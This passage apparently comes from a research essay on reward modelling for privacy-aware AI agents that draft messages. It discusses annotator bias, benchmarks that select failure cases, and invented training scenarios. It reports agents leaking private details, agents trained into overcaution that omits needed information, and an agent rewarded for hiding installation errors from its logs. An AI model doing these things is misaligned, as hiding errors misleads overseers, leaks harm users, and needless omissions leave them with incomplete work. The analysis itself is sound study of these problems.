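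An example, which is not from any of these studies, shows which errors this protects against. Dana's agent has written two drafts of a message to Martin. Draft A says that Dana has a medical appointment on Thursday, may need Friday to recover, and could meet on Monday. Draft B says only that she can't make Thursday and asks for another day. Suppose draft A has a usefulness of 5 and draft B of 2, and a draft's score is its usefulness minus its privacy harm. Suppose also that everyone marks a draft as a leak if its privacy harm is 3 or more.

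| Who judges | Privacy cost of A and B | Score of A and B | Share preferring A | Marked as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals like Dana | 2 and 0 | 3 and 2 | 73% | Neither |
| Annotators who add 2 to every draft | 4 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 73% | A |
| Annotators who add 1 for each personal detail | 4 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 27% | A |

Annotators who distrust any email from an agent mark down both drafts equally, so they still prefer draft A as often as principals do. Annotators who are too strict about each detail mark down draft A twice, for the appointment and for the recovery, and don't mark down draft B. Most of them therefore prefer draft B, which principals like less, and an agent trained on their choices learns to leave out the reason and the suggested day.

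The yes/no label is wrong in both cases, because either error puts draft A over the threshold. PrivacyAlign's trained reward model learns from yes/no leak labels as well as preferences. It also must label each message as leaking or not before scoring it, so a mistaken leak label may lower the score.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) offers some experimental support for the cancellation. The researchers trained reward models on ratings of general helpfulness that they had deliberately corrupted. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference. With a quarter of the labels replaced at random, accuracy on one standard test was still 80%, and it fell to about 53%, close to chance, only when all the labels were random. Neither kind of corruption resembles a bias against one feature of a message, such as personal detail.

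Collecting more labels does not remove such a bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about annotators whose judgment shifts under stress. Averaging more labels shrinks errors that are independent and centred on the right answer, but errors that mostly point the same way remain, even when annotators work independently. In the example, a thousand over-strict annotators would only make the developer more certain that people prefer draft B.

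Random errors can also cause trouble because they are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models memorise mistaken patterns in their training data, and notes that disagreement is higher on ambiguous prompts. An agent like Dana's most needs guidance in those ambiguous cases.

Comparisons also do not cancel errors caused by missing information. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that hides the error messages from a failed installation. A person who sees only the resulting log may prefer it to one that shows the errors, and training then rewards the agent for hiding them. Similarly, an annotator who has never seen the agent's record can mistake an incomplete email for a complete one. The judge in PrivacyAlign can partly correct for this because it reads the record. The trained reward model also reads the record,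 but it learns to reproduce the answers of annotators who had not seen it.

If an error in the level of approval cancels out when drafts are compared, the agent also cannot learn the correct level from those comparisons. It learns that draft A is better than draft B, but not whether draft A is good enough to send without asking Dana.

### Choosing scenarios because agents fail on them

Training an agent on cases that agents get wrong makes sense, because it learns little from a scenario in which every model already writes a good message. But such cases poorly represent the messages a real agent sends, and so does a test set built the same way.

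Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 emails from Dana's agent resemble PrivacyAlign's scenarios. If training cuts the leak rate in those 50 from 56% to 29%, it prevents about 14 leaks. If it also makes the agent too cautious elsewhere, so that 3% of the other 950 emails leave out something necessary, it adds about 29 incomplete emails. The tradeoff might be worthwhile, because Dana can correct an incomplete email but can't take back a leak. But the developer wouldn't know about the incomplete emails, because the test contains no ordinary emails.

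*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) notes that earlier datasets consist mostly of cases where sharing is inappropriate, and introduces a dataset that also includes cases where sharing is fine. PrivacyAlign has some protection against overcaution because it scores omissions, but all its scenarios contain a temptation to leak.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, select scenarios even more aggressively. Their program repeatedly alters everyday requests and favours versions in which an agent completes the task but also discloses something it shouldn't. On the resulting 117 scenarios, 15 agents leaked 68% of the time on average. They advise using such rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often agents leak in real use.

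Even the ranking of models depends on the scenarios. In PrivacyAlign, GPT-5.4-mini leaked somewhat less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (28% against 34%), but in Goel and Gurevych's test it leaked far more often (61% against 14%). The two tests also differ in their prompts and scoring, so the scenarios may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a developer can't assume that the agent with the lower leak rate in one set of invented scenarios will leak less when it works for real people.

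### The case for invented scenarios

Real messages would make better training data, but Tamber and colleagues point out that collecting and sharing people's private interactions with their agents would itself violate their privacy. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of data as a constant problem for privacy research that grows more urgent as people give agents access to their files. Invented scenarios also cover rare disasters, such as an agent revealing a safehouse, so agents can be trained to avoid them before one happens.

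Developers could also use model-generated labels instead of human judgments, but these contain some strange errors. Tamber and colleagues found a *PrivacyLens* case in which a user wants to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the labels treat the user's questions for the doctor as sensitive. In the data for CI-RL, an enquiry to a spa is supposed to leave out the kind of massage the customer wants. About 5% of the examples in that dataset both reward and penalise the same text.

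Rewards without human labels also produced worse agents. After training with CI-RL, 21.9% of Nemotron's messages were free of both faults, compared with 32.6% after training with the judge that was given annotations. This comparison favours the judge somewhat, because CI-RL used its own training scenarios and the models that scored the test were also given human annotations. In a more direct comparison, Tamber and colleagues found that the agent got worse when the judge was an untrained model without annotations, whereas the same kind of judge with annotations was their best source of reward.

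The benefit also carried over to *PrivacyLens*, which was not used in training. The share of Nemotron's messages that leaked fell from 49% to 38%, and their average helpfulness rose slightly. The *PrivacyLens* labels have the flaws just described, so this is modest evidence that the agent learned more than the quirks of PrivacyAlign.

Judgments from strangers are therefore better than no human judgments, at least for these small models. None of these comparisons included judgments from principals. The training scenarios are invented because private messages are hard to publish, but researchers could still run a private check. They could leave consenting users' drafts on the users' own computers and publish only how often the users' answers matched the reward.

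### When annotators really disagree

Half or more of the training pairs have only two or three annotations, and the reward model learns from their average. A clear preference for one draft counts as 2, a clear preference for the other as −2, and a tie as 0. If one annotator clearly prefers draft A and another clearly prefers draft B, the average is 0, the same as if both had found the drafts equally good. The reward model then learns to score the two drafts equally, although each would upset one of the two people.

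Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may be a real feature of privacy rather than noise to average away, and that their reward can't exactly match any one user's preferences. Their annotators were also a fairly narrow group. All had a university degree, spoke fluent English, and had made at least 200 earlier submissions on the platform, with an approval rate of 99% or higher.

Averaging people's judgments is easier to defend when a message concerns someone other than Dana, such as her sister, because the views of many people are a reasonable starting point for working out the norm. If the message mentions only Dana's own illness, the average of strangers' opinions should count for much less against what she wants to tell Martin.

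A developer could show the judge that reads annotations Dana's own reactions to earlier drafts when a message is about her, and strangers' annotations when it is about other people. The judge would then need a rule for messages that mention both, such as a message telling Martin that Dana is taking her sister to the hospital.
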